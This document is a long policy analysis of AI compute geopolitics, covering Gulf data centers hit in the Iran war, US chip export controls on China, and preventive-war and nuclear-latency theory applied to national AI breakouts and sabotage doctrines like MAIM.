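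Iranian drones struck Amazon's Gulf data centers on March 1, 2026, damaging two sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from its own fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence operations. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried in September. The same report described no strike on Stargate UAE, which Iran had threatened in April.

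An attack on Stargate UAE would destroy its chips within hours, though OpenAI could move its weights and many of its customers elsewhere nearly as fast. Losing the first 200 megawatts would slow a converted American project by only about 1 percent, so a rival trying to stop a breakout would gain very little. It might still bomb the site as a warning, because hitting Abu Dhabi is less dangerous than hitting Texas. As the campus grew, an attack would do more damage, and Washington would have more reason to defend the site. Brookings warns that data centers abroad could lead to new American security commitments, much as dependence on Taiwan's chip factories has given the United States more to lose there.

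The war has also raised insurance costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. At that rate, insuring all of Stargate UAE's $30 billion first phase would cost $1.5 billion. Insurers have reduced how much they will cover, too.

### The democratic coalition and the case for the Gulf

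In the "Compute Coalition" paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy say the United States should build more of its foreign compute in democracies. They propose a loose network of countries, without a treaty or a formal organization. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, cooperate on scarce supplies such as critical minerals, do joint research on AI security and share standards for reporting incidents. Canada could offer hydropower, Northern Europe a cool climate, and Australia sun. In return, allies would get tax revenue and more say over how companies develop AI.

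Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue in part that the Gulf is too small. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Constant use at that level would take about 880 terawatt-hours a year, while all the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 in 2023. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, Zanon (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus alone could use the equivalent of a quarter of current Emirati electricity demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also worry about Gulf governments' close ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the danger of war.

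The plan's weakness is that most of the allied compute does not exist yet. By the paper's own count, all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation.

The Gulf offers money, energy and governments that can tell state utilities to put AI first. In the Carnegie model, under prewar conditions, a data center in the Emirates was worth 3.5 percent more over its life than one in the United States. A short war would make it worth 1.7 percent less, and a long war 7.8 percent less. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended continued partnership with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in compute. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, received the same 35,000-chip allowance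 as G42 in November 2025 and announced a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI.

Dependence on American chips has also given Washington influence in the Gulf. According to The Next Web, G42 removed its Huawei equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers. A European ally might have refused such terms. Washington keeps this influence only while it still has something to withhold. Leber and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the coalition paper, object to the July rule for this reason.

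For an American breakout, the number of host countries may matter as much as their politics. Suppose each host has a 20 percent chance of withholding its compute in a crisis. If one country hosts all the foreign compute, the chance of losing all of it is also 20 percent. If the compute is divided equally among five countries that decide independently, that chance falls to about 0.03 percent, although the average loss is still 20 percent. But democratic allies would probably not decide independently, because many would object to a breakout for the same reasons.

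### Nuclear weapons on allied soil

The United States has long kept some of its most dangerous technology abroad. It stores about a hundred nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, including in Germany, Italy and Turkey. The hosts provide the land and, in most cases, aircraft that could carry the bombs in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and only the American president can release the codes that arm them. The bombs are clearly part of the American arsenal, even though the hosts control the land around them.

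After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut outside power for about a week to Incirlik Air Base, where American bombs were stored. They also arrested the base's Turkish commander. The base ran on generators, and the bombs needed very little electricity, whereas a gigawatt of AI chips would have stopped as soon as its backup power ran out.

The United States could also have flown the bombs home, as it did with those in Greece in 2001. Removing the chips from Stargate UAE would be harder, because at full size it would have about 500,000 of them in some 7,000 racks that each weigh more than a ton. A seized chip will also run any compatible model its new owner loads, whereas a stolen bomb is very hard to use without its code.

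The bombs also sit unused, so the host loses nothing in daily life if Washington takes them back. But a data center serves the host's own ministries and businesses, so the host has a reason to resist its conversion. NATO countries have spent decades working out how to consult each other about using nuclear weapons. The July rule determines who may receive AI chips in the Emirates, but not who may use them in an emergency or whether either government has to ask the other first.

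## Export controls and the incentive for a preventive strike

In 2026 the United States reopened sales of one fairly powerful AI chip to China, then tried to stop Chinese companies from renting better ones abroad. If the controls work, they give the United States more warning of a Chinese breakout, but they also give China a reason to act before it falls further behind.

### The controls in December 2026

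The United States began restricting exports of AI chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls targeted advanced AI from the start, not the chip industry. According to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, new licensing in January 2026 gave Nvidia a way to sell its H200 to Chinese buyers again. Nvidia's newest chips are at least 2.5 times as fast as an H200.

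For most of the year, Chinese companies could rent those newer chips in other countries. In May, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted that no cap applied to rented compute and that nobody outside the cloud companies seemed to know how much China was renting. A rule against such rentals from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

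According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s at nearly 16,000 units each. Those chips would need 42 years to complete a training run as large as the biggest of 2025.

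Data centers already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off the service. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that companies there will pass the chips on. It makes an exception for American buyers.

The threshold applies to each data center or linked group of data centers. A Chinese lab could therefore rent 38,000 H100s by staying just under the limit with each of fifty unconnected operators. Those chips would be useless for one giant training run but adequate for research agents. The rule may also face a legal challenge. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that existing controls did not clearly cover rented compute and supports a bill to give BIS authority over it.

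Smuggling is a bigger gap. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to SemiAnalysis data cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the first Colossus, or about 1.9 million at that of the GB200. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei had earlier used a proxy to obtain TSMC processors equivalent to about another million H100s. House Democrats are now examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

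### How much compute China has

The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips, because many of its chips are slow. These are Epoch AI estimates reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year from 15 million H100-equivalents in January, it was about 24 million by mid-2026. China's share, a tenth, would be 2.4 million, and the American share about 17 million. Figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply a world total of 44 million, but they include sites still under construction.

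Huawei's sales provide a rough check. By the end of March it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 600,000 older 910B chips, each equivalent to perhaps half a 910C. Together these equal about 0.9 million H100s. Adding the smuggled Nvidia chips raises the total to between 1.9 and 2.8 million, before counting chips that China bought legally. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, which might count a smuggled chip under the country it passed through. A range of 2 to 4 million therefore seems reasonable for the whole country, not counting rented compute.

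Huawei's data center at Horinger is one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images. Four buildings can supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment, and three of them are running. They hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it.

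Horinger has only about 3 percent of China's estimated compute. The rest is spread across smaller sites, some of which presumably hold chips that their owners conceal. Export controls therefore reduce China's compute but also make the remainder harder to estimate.

### How much time the controls buy

Gan compares several ways of slowing a follower that needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, cutting its own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving diffusion adds 2.9. Diffusion matters more in this scenario because the follower relies mostly on it at the start, while slower growth in compute takes time to have much effect. These results come from assumed inputs, not measurements of China, and Gan does not model what each policy would cost or whether it could work.

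American policy has been less consistent on diffusion than on chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. But the November rule also removed an earlier control on model weight exports that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

Gan's ranking applies to a follower that learns mostly from the leader. The next table applies the same equations to a China that learns nothing from the United States and relies on its own compute. It assumes equally efficient chips and software and, except in the last row, compute that doubles every six months. The third column gives the time to get from the start of Gan's capability index to its end, which is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

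| China's compute | Catch-up time from six months behind | Time to cross the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the American stock | 4.4 months | 18 months |
| Mid-2026 estimate plus 3 million H200s | 7.3 months | 25 months |
| Mid-2026 estimate, a seventh of the American stock | 10 months | 31 months |
| The same, but doubling only once a year | 11.5 months | 43 months |

Slower growth in compute adds about six weeks to the time needed to catch up but a year to the longer time needed to reach superintelligence, because the difference in compute has more time to build up. Chip controls are therefore more valuable against a breakout to superintelligence than Gan's comparison suggests, unless the breakout is very short.

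The figure of three million H200s comes from CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which estimates that selling China that many in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In the table, the sale would shorten China's breakout time by about six months.

### Why a declining state might attack

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why two governments would fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers applies to preventive war. A state that expects to become weaker may attack now, even if it doesn't fear being attacked, because its rival will later be strong enough to demand more. The rival could promise, perhaps sincerely, to limit its demands, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

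Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that this mechanism depends on a large, rapid shift in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining one as it goes. A simplified version treats everything the two states dispute as a stake worth 1. The declining state gains by attacking if

*s* × (*p* − *p*′) > *c* + *g*

where *p* is the share it can expect at today's balance of power, *p*′ is the share it expects after the shift, and *s* is the chance that an attack prevents the shift. The cost of war is *c*, and *g* is the most the rival can hand over now in a form it cannot take back.

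Suppose the declining state expects its share to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. It would lose 0.2 in a war, and its rival can offer it 0.05 not to attack, so attacking means giving up 0.25 in total. If an attack is certain to work, the state gains 0.4 by preventing the decline, so it attacks. If the attack has a one in two chance of working, the expected gain is only 0.2, and the state does better to wait.

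Powell's model concerns shifts in actual power. Gan points out that during an AI pause, a rival's capacity to break out can grow while the visible gap stays the same, so a government that watched only its rival's AI models would miss the shift.

### China's fears and America's

China is the declining state in compute. The United States has a larger share of new compute than of the existing stock, so the gap is growing, partly because of the controls. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the others, *p*′ would be close to zero and the case for acting early would be strong. China's published plans suggest it does not believe this yet, since they focus on adopting ordinary AI, where a country with a seventh of America's compute can still do well.

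If Beijing did change its mind, its most useful target would be the chip factories in Taiwan, which supply the United States with most of its new compute. Export controls reduce what China would lose if those factories stopped, because they already keep it from buying Taiwan's best AI chips. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a war game in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This was one moderator's judgment, and China would still lose many lives and a great deal of trade in an invasion.

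The opposite worry is that the United States might attack before China can make enough chips of its own. Current forecasts give the United States little reason to hurry. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, for about 99 times as much compute in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own memory output that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

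An American government that trusted these numbers could reasonably wait. It would be more likely to panic over something the numbers don't cover, such as a stolen model or a new Chinese training method. Washington would then have to decide quickly and on poor evidence, whereas a slow change in chip production would give it years to negotiate.

### Safety for one country, fear for the other

The controls widen only the American warning margin. Suppose each country needs 12 months in total to detect a breakout and respond. Using the figures in the table, the United States has a margin of 19 months against a Chinese breakout, but would have only 13 if China received the three million H200s. China has a margin of six months against an 18-month American breakout, whether or not it receives the chips.

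Export controls are dangerous if China expects to be in a weaker position later, even if it does not resent them. Resentment could also make Chinese leaders less willing to accept inspections or believe American assurances.

A chip sale is one of the few concessions the United States could not easily take back. It could cancel an export license after the next trade dispute, but H200s already in Chinese data centers would keep running for years. In Powell's terms, delivered chips count toward *g*, while promises of future chips mostly do not. However, selling more chips to reassure China also shortens China's breakout time.

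Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections or limits on large training runs, but its recent behavior makes that offer less credible. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments traditionally changed export controls only in response to security risks or a rival's conduct, but that the United States now uses them as leverage in negotiations. China has less reason to accept inspections in return for chips if it can get the chips through a trade deal, and accepting gives it less security if it might still lose them in a trade dispute.

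The controls probably give the United States more time, though much less than they would without smuggling. They are safest while Beijing sees AI mainly as an economic technology, and would become more dangerous if Beijing came to see superintelligence as decisive.

### The CNAS report on stopping Chinese AGI

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 27, 2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It considers four situations: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close, one has it, or both have it. It recommends that Washington hold a "scenario exercise" to work out when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends tracking China's progress, talking to Beijing about AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

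The report recommends rehearsing the decision and does not call for an attack. News coverage focused on the military options. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. It also quotes him as saying that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and that conventional weapons could destroy data centers, though bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. At an event in early September, Stokes said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

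OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that critics widely called the idea reckless. The entry overstates the think tank's report by treating it as a proposal for strikes. Still, publicly rehearsing strikes could have some of the same effects as threatening them. Chinese planners might respond by hardening or hiding their data centers, and American analysts might then take this as evidence of a breakout.

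The report's own analysis also weakens the case for attacking. Stokes finds that AGI is not the main goal of China's AI community and may never be. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength. Military preemption was already part of the debate when an earlier article, CNAS (2025), urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

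Bombing the known sites would also achieve little, and it would require the United States to attack the territory of a nuclear power. Horinger and the two Chinese sites of similar size have about a tenth of China's estimated compute. Destroying all three would slow a converted national project by about 5 percent under the square-root rule, and replacement chips would reduce that effect.

### When states attacked nuclear programs

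Governments have faced similar choices about rivals' nuclear programs since the 1940s, and they have often decided against an attack.

| Program | What the rival did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, late 1940s | American officials discussed preventive war, and Truman rejected it | First test in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack | First test in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack | China kept building its arsenal |
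| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret program |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India considered an attack | Tests in 1998 |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States planned a strike, then negotiated | First test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed several sites | A wider war in 2026 |

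Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and their attackers had much stronger air forces. North Korea had no proven bomb in 1994 either, but its artillery could hit Seoul. China had only a small arsenal in 1969, but it was enough to make a Soviet attack very risky. Attacks on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state are rare. In 1991, during a war that had already begun, Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor but missed.

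A strike by the United States or China on the other's data centers would resemble the cases in which governments held back, because both countries have nuclear weapons and each has far more sites to strike than Iraq or Syria had. Covert sabotage is more consistent with what governments have done in the past. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, did not start a war.

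The American decision in 1964 also shows where the comparison could fail. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that China could rebuild what it lost, so both *p* − *p*′ and *s* in the inequality above were small. A government convinced that superintelligence would give its rival lasting dominance would estimate *p* − *p*′ to be much higher, and might accept a risk that the United States refused in 1964.

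India and Pakistan reduced this fear without giving up their nuclear programs by agreeing in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. A similar agreement on data centers would reassure China and the United States about preventive strikes, but it would also forbid the physical attacks that are MAIM's last resort.

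## Whether latent capacity stabilizes deterrence

A government that fears a rival's breakout has less reason to attack, or to break out itself, if it is confident it could respond in time. Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 about whether the mere capacity to build a weapon can provide that confidence or instead gives everyone a reason to hurry.

### Deterrence without weapons

Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea that latent capacity stabilizes deterrence to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. Because the authority could not have defended its plants against their host countries, the planners wanted to spread similar plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and would not fall behind.

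The writer Jonathan Schell built a disarmament plan on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Countries would dismantle all their nuclear weapons but stay ready, within agreed limits, to rebuild them. Any country that rearmed would soon face rearmed rivals, so "factory would deter factory". Michael Mazarr, who later wrote one of the RAND proposals on resilience, edited a 1997 book on a milder version, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Governments would take the warheads off their missiles but keep the ability to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

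In AI, commercial data centers could serve the same purpose as Schell's factories. A government that could respond to a rival's breakout with its own would not need to start one first to be safe.

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn gave a reason not to disarm too far. Ten hidden bombs would hardly matter to a country with a thousand but would matter enormously to a country with none. The same is true of chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add only 1 percent to the ten million in the earlier conversion example. If every country had dismantled its AI data centers, the same cluster might be the most powerful in the world. Dismantling would lengthen most breakouts but also make cheating more valuable.

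### Schelling's reply

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped to create the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought a world like Schell's would be dangerous. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he argued that what matters is how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon. Countries that had given up their weapons would still have plans to rebuild them, so "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." When a major war seemed likely, each country would have to assume that the others were rearming. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's nuclear facilities, or threaten to, and demand surrender.

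Schelling acknowledged that the promise of a prompt response might deter rearmament. He also imagined governments agreeing in a crisis to rearm together, building only small arsenals under inspection. Two governments could similarly run AI breakouts at the same time, which might preserve the balance between them but would double the number of projects that could lose control of their AI.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, objected that only weapons deter, not the factories that could make them. He also worried that a country might quickly seize a limited target, such as Hamburg, before anyone had rearmed, then count on its rivals not to start a nuclear war to get it back. A country with a temporary lead in AI could try something similar.

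Mazarr replied that a race to rearm need not end in an attack, because governments were unlikely to adopt plans to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford was not persuaded, arguing that unless the slower country's facilities could survive an attack, the faster one would have a strong reason to strike while it had the only weapons. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, looks for conditions, including time, under which states would have little incentive to rearm merely because they fear an adversary might.

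### Two states and two breakout times

Suppose two states have equal capacity, and each needs four months to detect the other's breakout and decide what to do. If one state's breakout takes 12 months, the other still has eight months to stop it. If the breakout takes three months, it ends a month before the other state has decided what to do.

The table gives illustrative values for one of the states, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one state starts alone with the longer breakout time, the other catches and stops it, and both lose something. With the shorter breakout time, the state that starts alone wins. If both start, each has an even chance of winning.

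| What happens | 12-month breakout | 3-month breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only the other state starts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only this state starts | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both start | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If a breakout takes 12 months, each state does better to wait whatever the other does, as Schell would expect. If it takes only three months, each does better to start, again regardless of the other's choice, even though both would prefer that neither started.

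Fear can produce the same result without any wish to dominate. Suppose a government worries so much about losing control of its own AI that it values winning at only 0.5, and an even race at 0.25. It would then rather wait if it knew its rival was waiting. But if *q* is the chance that the rival has started, a three-month breakout makes waiting the better choice only if

0.6 × (1 − *q*) > 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.25 × *q*

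so *q* has to be below about 29 percent. A crisis over Taiwan could push a government's estimate past that point with no new evidence about AI at all. Its rival might reason the same way and become more likely to start, which would make the fear more accurate. With a 12-month breakout, the same government would wait whatever it believed about its rival.

All this assumes that the state that waited can stop the breakout. If it responds with its own breakout instead, it finishes behind by

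lag = detection and decision time + responder's breakout time − starter's breakout time

For two equal states the lag is four months, whether a breakout takes 12 months or three. Matching is therefore a good response only if a state can recover from being four months behind. (In Li Gan's model of equal countries, no pause is possible if six months' worth of progress is decisive.)

If one state needs six months and the other 12, the faster one can take four months to detect the other's start and decide to respond, and still finish two months ahead. But if the faster state starts first, the slower one, after the same four-month delay, finishes ten months behind. Counting the two-month lead as a negative lag, the two lags add up to eight months, and they add up to twice the delay whatever the two build times. Extra capacity therefore makes one state safer from being overtaken only by making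 the other less safe, while faster detection helps both.

### Evidence from nuclear latency

Schell's world of disarmed but ready states has never existed, so the available evidence comes from countries that could build nuclear weapons while others already had them. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that if anyone attacked his country, it would arm itself with nuclear weapons. He added that whether this happened depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

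*Influence Without Arms* (2024), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examines whether such threats work. Its theory chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three kinds. A country can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and then use it in the same war, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. The threats are weak if the bomb would come too late or the stakes are too low to justify building it. They can also provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

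In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann described data on about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One of his tests covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and measures the similarity of their foreign policies by their votes at the United Nations. He matched pairs in which one rival gained the ability to make fissile material with comparable pairs, then compared how much that similarity changed in each group. If it rose by five points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect would be three points.

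The effect depended on whether the country was racing for a bomb. The rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 percent more similar, for at least six years, when it was not, but 10 to 32 percent less similar when it was. Fuhrmann also found that latent countries with restrained programs had fewer international crises and could deter rivals from building nuclear weapons. Those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. Countries racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of arms races and preventive attacks.

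These results fit the theory well, but UN votes are only indirect evidence about decisions about war. Governments also choose whether to restrain their nuclear programs, and one that feels safe may both show restraint and get along better with its rivals. Matching can only partly correct for this.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, were more pessimistic. They tested statistically whether enrichment and reprocessing plants improve a country's security and bargaining power, and concluded that latency "by itself provides few security benefits". The two findings may be compatible. For example, if latency improved relations by 10 percent for two restrained countries and worsened them by 20 percent for one that was racing, the average effect would be zero.

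Tristan Volpe has studied how countries use nuclear latency as a bargaining tool. A country that wants something in return for not building a bomb has to convince others that it could build one and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Progress toward a bomb makes the first claim more believable and the second less so. Volpe argued in 2017 that countries struggle to use their nuclear programs as leverage once they can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, because others then see the bomb as inevitable. His later book makes a similar argument, according to War on the Rocks. Fuhrmann is more optimistic and thinks that even countries with advanced programs can reassure others, for example by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work on explosives.

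### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI has no treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a country to comply with, and no research as obviously military as work on nuclear explosives for it to avoid. American companies pursue superintelligence openly, so a Chinese analyst using Fuhrmann's categories might put the United States with the countries racing for a bomb, the group in which latency made relations worse.

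A late response may also deter less with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack a year into a war would still be a catastrophe for the country that started the war, so the prospect can deter even with a long delay. A second superintelligence built a year after the first might restore the balance, but the first country might disable the data centers needed to build it before then.

The findings about alliances may transfer better. Japan's nuclear latency gives Washington a reason to keep reassuring Tokyo. If Europe could build adequate models of its own, American companies and officials would have a similar reason to offer it good terms.

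### Sabotage as the response

Under MAIM, a state responds to a breakout by sabotaging it instead of matching it. Matching works best if a country's compute can survive an attack, but MAIM depends on that compute staying vulnerable. A government that dispersed its data centers to make sure it could match a breakout would therefore weaken MAIM.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. AI progress comes in small steps, none of which looks worth a war, and an attack on a data center might fail or only delay the project. A Chinese threat might also not be believable, because the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer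 the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also still regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because preemption doesn't need retaliation that is certain to succeed. They expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it shows only that the alternatives to MAIM are dangerous too.

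MAIM's proponents are less convincing when they say that it does not depend on the target knowing who attacked it. The risk of anonymous sabotage could discourage a project. But they also want mild sabotage to serve as a warning, and a government can't heed a warning unless it knows who sent it and what would make the attacks stop.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic problem. A country that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a country whose project gets sabotaged. It may as well try. In the two-state example, a state that started a 12-month breakout alone got 0.5, because its rival always stopped it. If it instead had a chance *r* of getting through and winning, starting would be worth

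0.8 × *r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*)

The expected payoff from starting exceeds the 0.6 from waiting once *r* is above one third, so sabotage has to work at least two times in three to deter an attempt. If a failed attempt still left the state with 0.6, even a tiny chance of getting through would make starting worthwhile. Attacks on compute that cause only short delays would make this problem worse.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still be useful against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and the threat might steer it away from the riskiest methods, such as fully automated recursion. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could slow a race, but slowing a race achieves less than the standoff in which nobody races.

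### Nuclear arsenals and the value of winning

The case for starting first is much weaker if nuclear weapons would still protect the loser. Suppose that, with this protection, winning in the three-month example were worth 0.55, losing 0.45 and an even race 0.5. A government would then start only if it thought the chance that its rival had started was above 50 percent, rather than above 29 percent.

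*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that nuclear arsenals might survive a rival's AGI. Warheads are simple devices that work without computers, hackers cannot reach them through a network, and submarines have a very large ocean to hide in. Better sensors would help find them, but physics limits how far a useful signal can travel through churning seawater. A government that still felt threatened could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. Either would make the arsenal harder to disarm but an accidental war more likely.

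Even an intact nuclear arsenal would not protect all of a country's interests. Goldstein and Salib expect that if China won the race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. A country that won could also fight proxy wars with little to fear. Countries without nuclear weapons would depend even more on whether their allies were willing to defend them.

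Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite, that a lead in AI could weaken deterrence by making it cheaper to disarm a rival. Disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive because adding a missile is cheaper than stopping one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, a country can spend $100 million on 100 more missiles and force its rival to spend $1 billion to stop them. Pimpale suggests that AI could automate most of the engineering and cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, so the rival would need only $10 million. By the mid-2030s, the country leading in AI might then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

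A first strike would still have to accomplish four difficult tasks at once: preventing a launch on warning, and destroying the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos. If the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of success at each task, it would fail at one or more of them almost one time in five. Its untested interceptors would then have to stop whatever survived.

The projects Pimpale describes would also be easy to see. Nobody can put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit secretly, so a lagging nuclear power would probably get a second warning after the AI breakout. But Pimpale points out that attacks on AI projects work only before the leader has trained its best systems. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent later might therefore attack before anyone had built interceptors, as preventive-war theory predicts. Doubts that the leader would gain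 a decisive advantage make a crisis less dangerous only if both governments share them.

### When each side is right

Schell's argument works best when breakouts are slow compared with detection. Preparation can help, because a government that had already planned its response might decide in two months instead of four. But the same plans, contracts and legal powers would also speed up its own breakout, and its rival could not tell whether they were meant for a response or a breakout. If both countries prepare, they gain warning time only if preparation shortens their responses by more months than it shortens their breakouts.

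His argument also holds only if the slower state can recover from the other's lead. A nuclear arsenal, a stolen model or the ordinary spread of methods could make a four-month lag tolerable. Schelling's fears are more justified if the first state to finish can use its lead to stop the second.

The threatened response also has to be believable. A threat to match a breakout is fairly easy to believe, because a frightened government would want to race anyway, but carrying it out would mean taking the same risk of losing control of the AI. Sabotage avoids that risk but could start a war, so a rival has more reason to think a threat of sabotage is a bluff.

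Capacity is currently far from balanced. In the earlier estimates, a breakout would take the United States about 18 months and China about 31 if both started from the same level of AI. If each country took four months to detect the other's breakout and decide to respond, the United States could start after China and still finish nine months ahead, while China would finish 17 months behind if the United States started first. The United States' latent capacity therefore gives it good reason to wait, but China cannot rely on matching a US breakout and would have to depend on sabotage, theft or its nuclear arsenal.

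With the three million H200s considered earlier, China would need only about 25 months to break out. If the United States started first, China would finish 11 months behind instead of 17. If China started first, the United States could still respond and finish three months ahead. On these numbers, some movement toward balance would make China less desperate without making the United States unsafe. The United States would lose its three-month lead once China's breakout time fell to 22 months.
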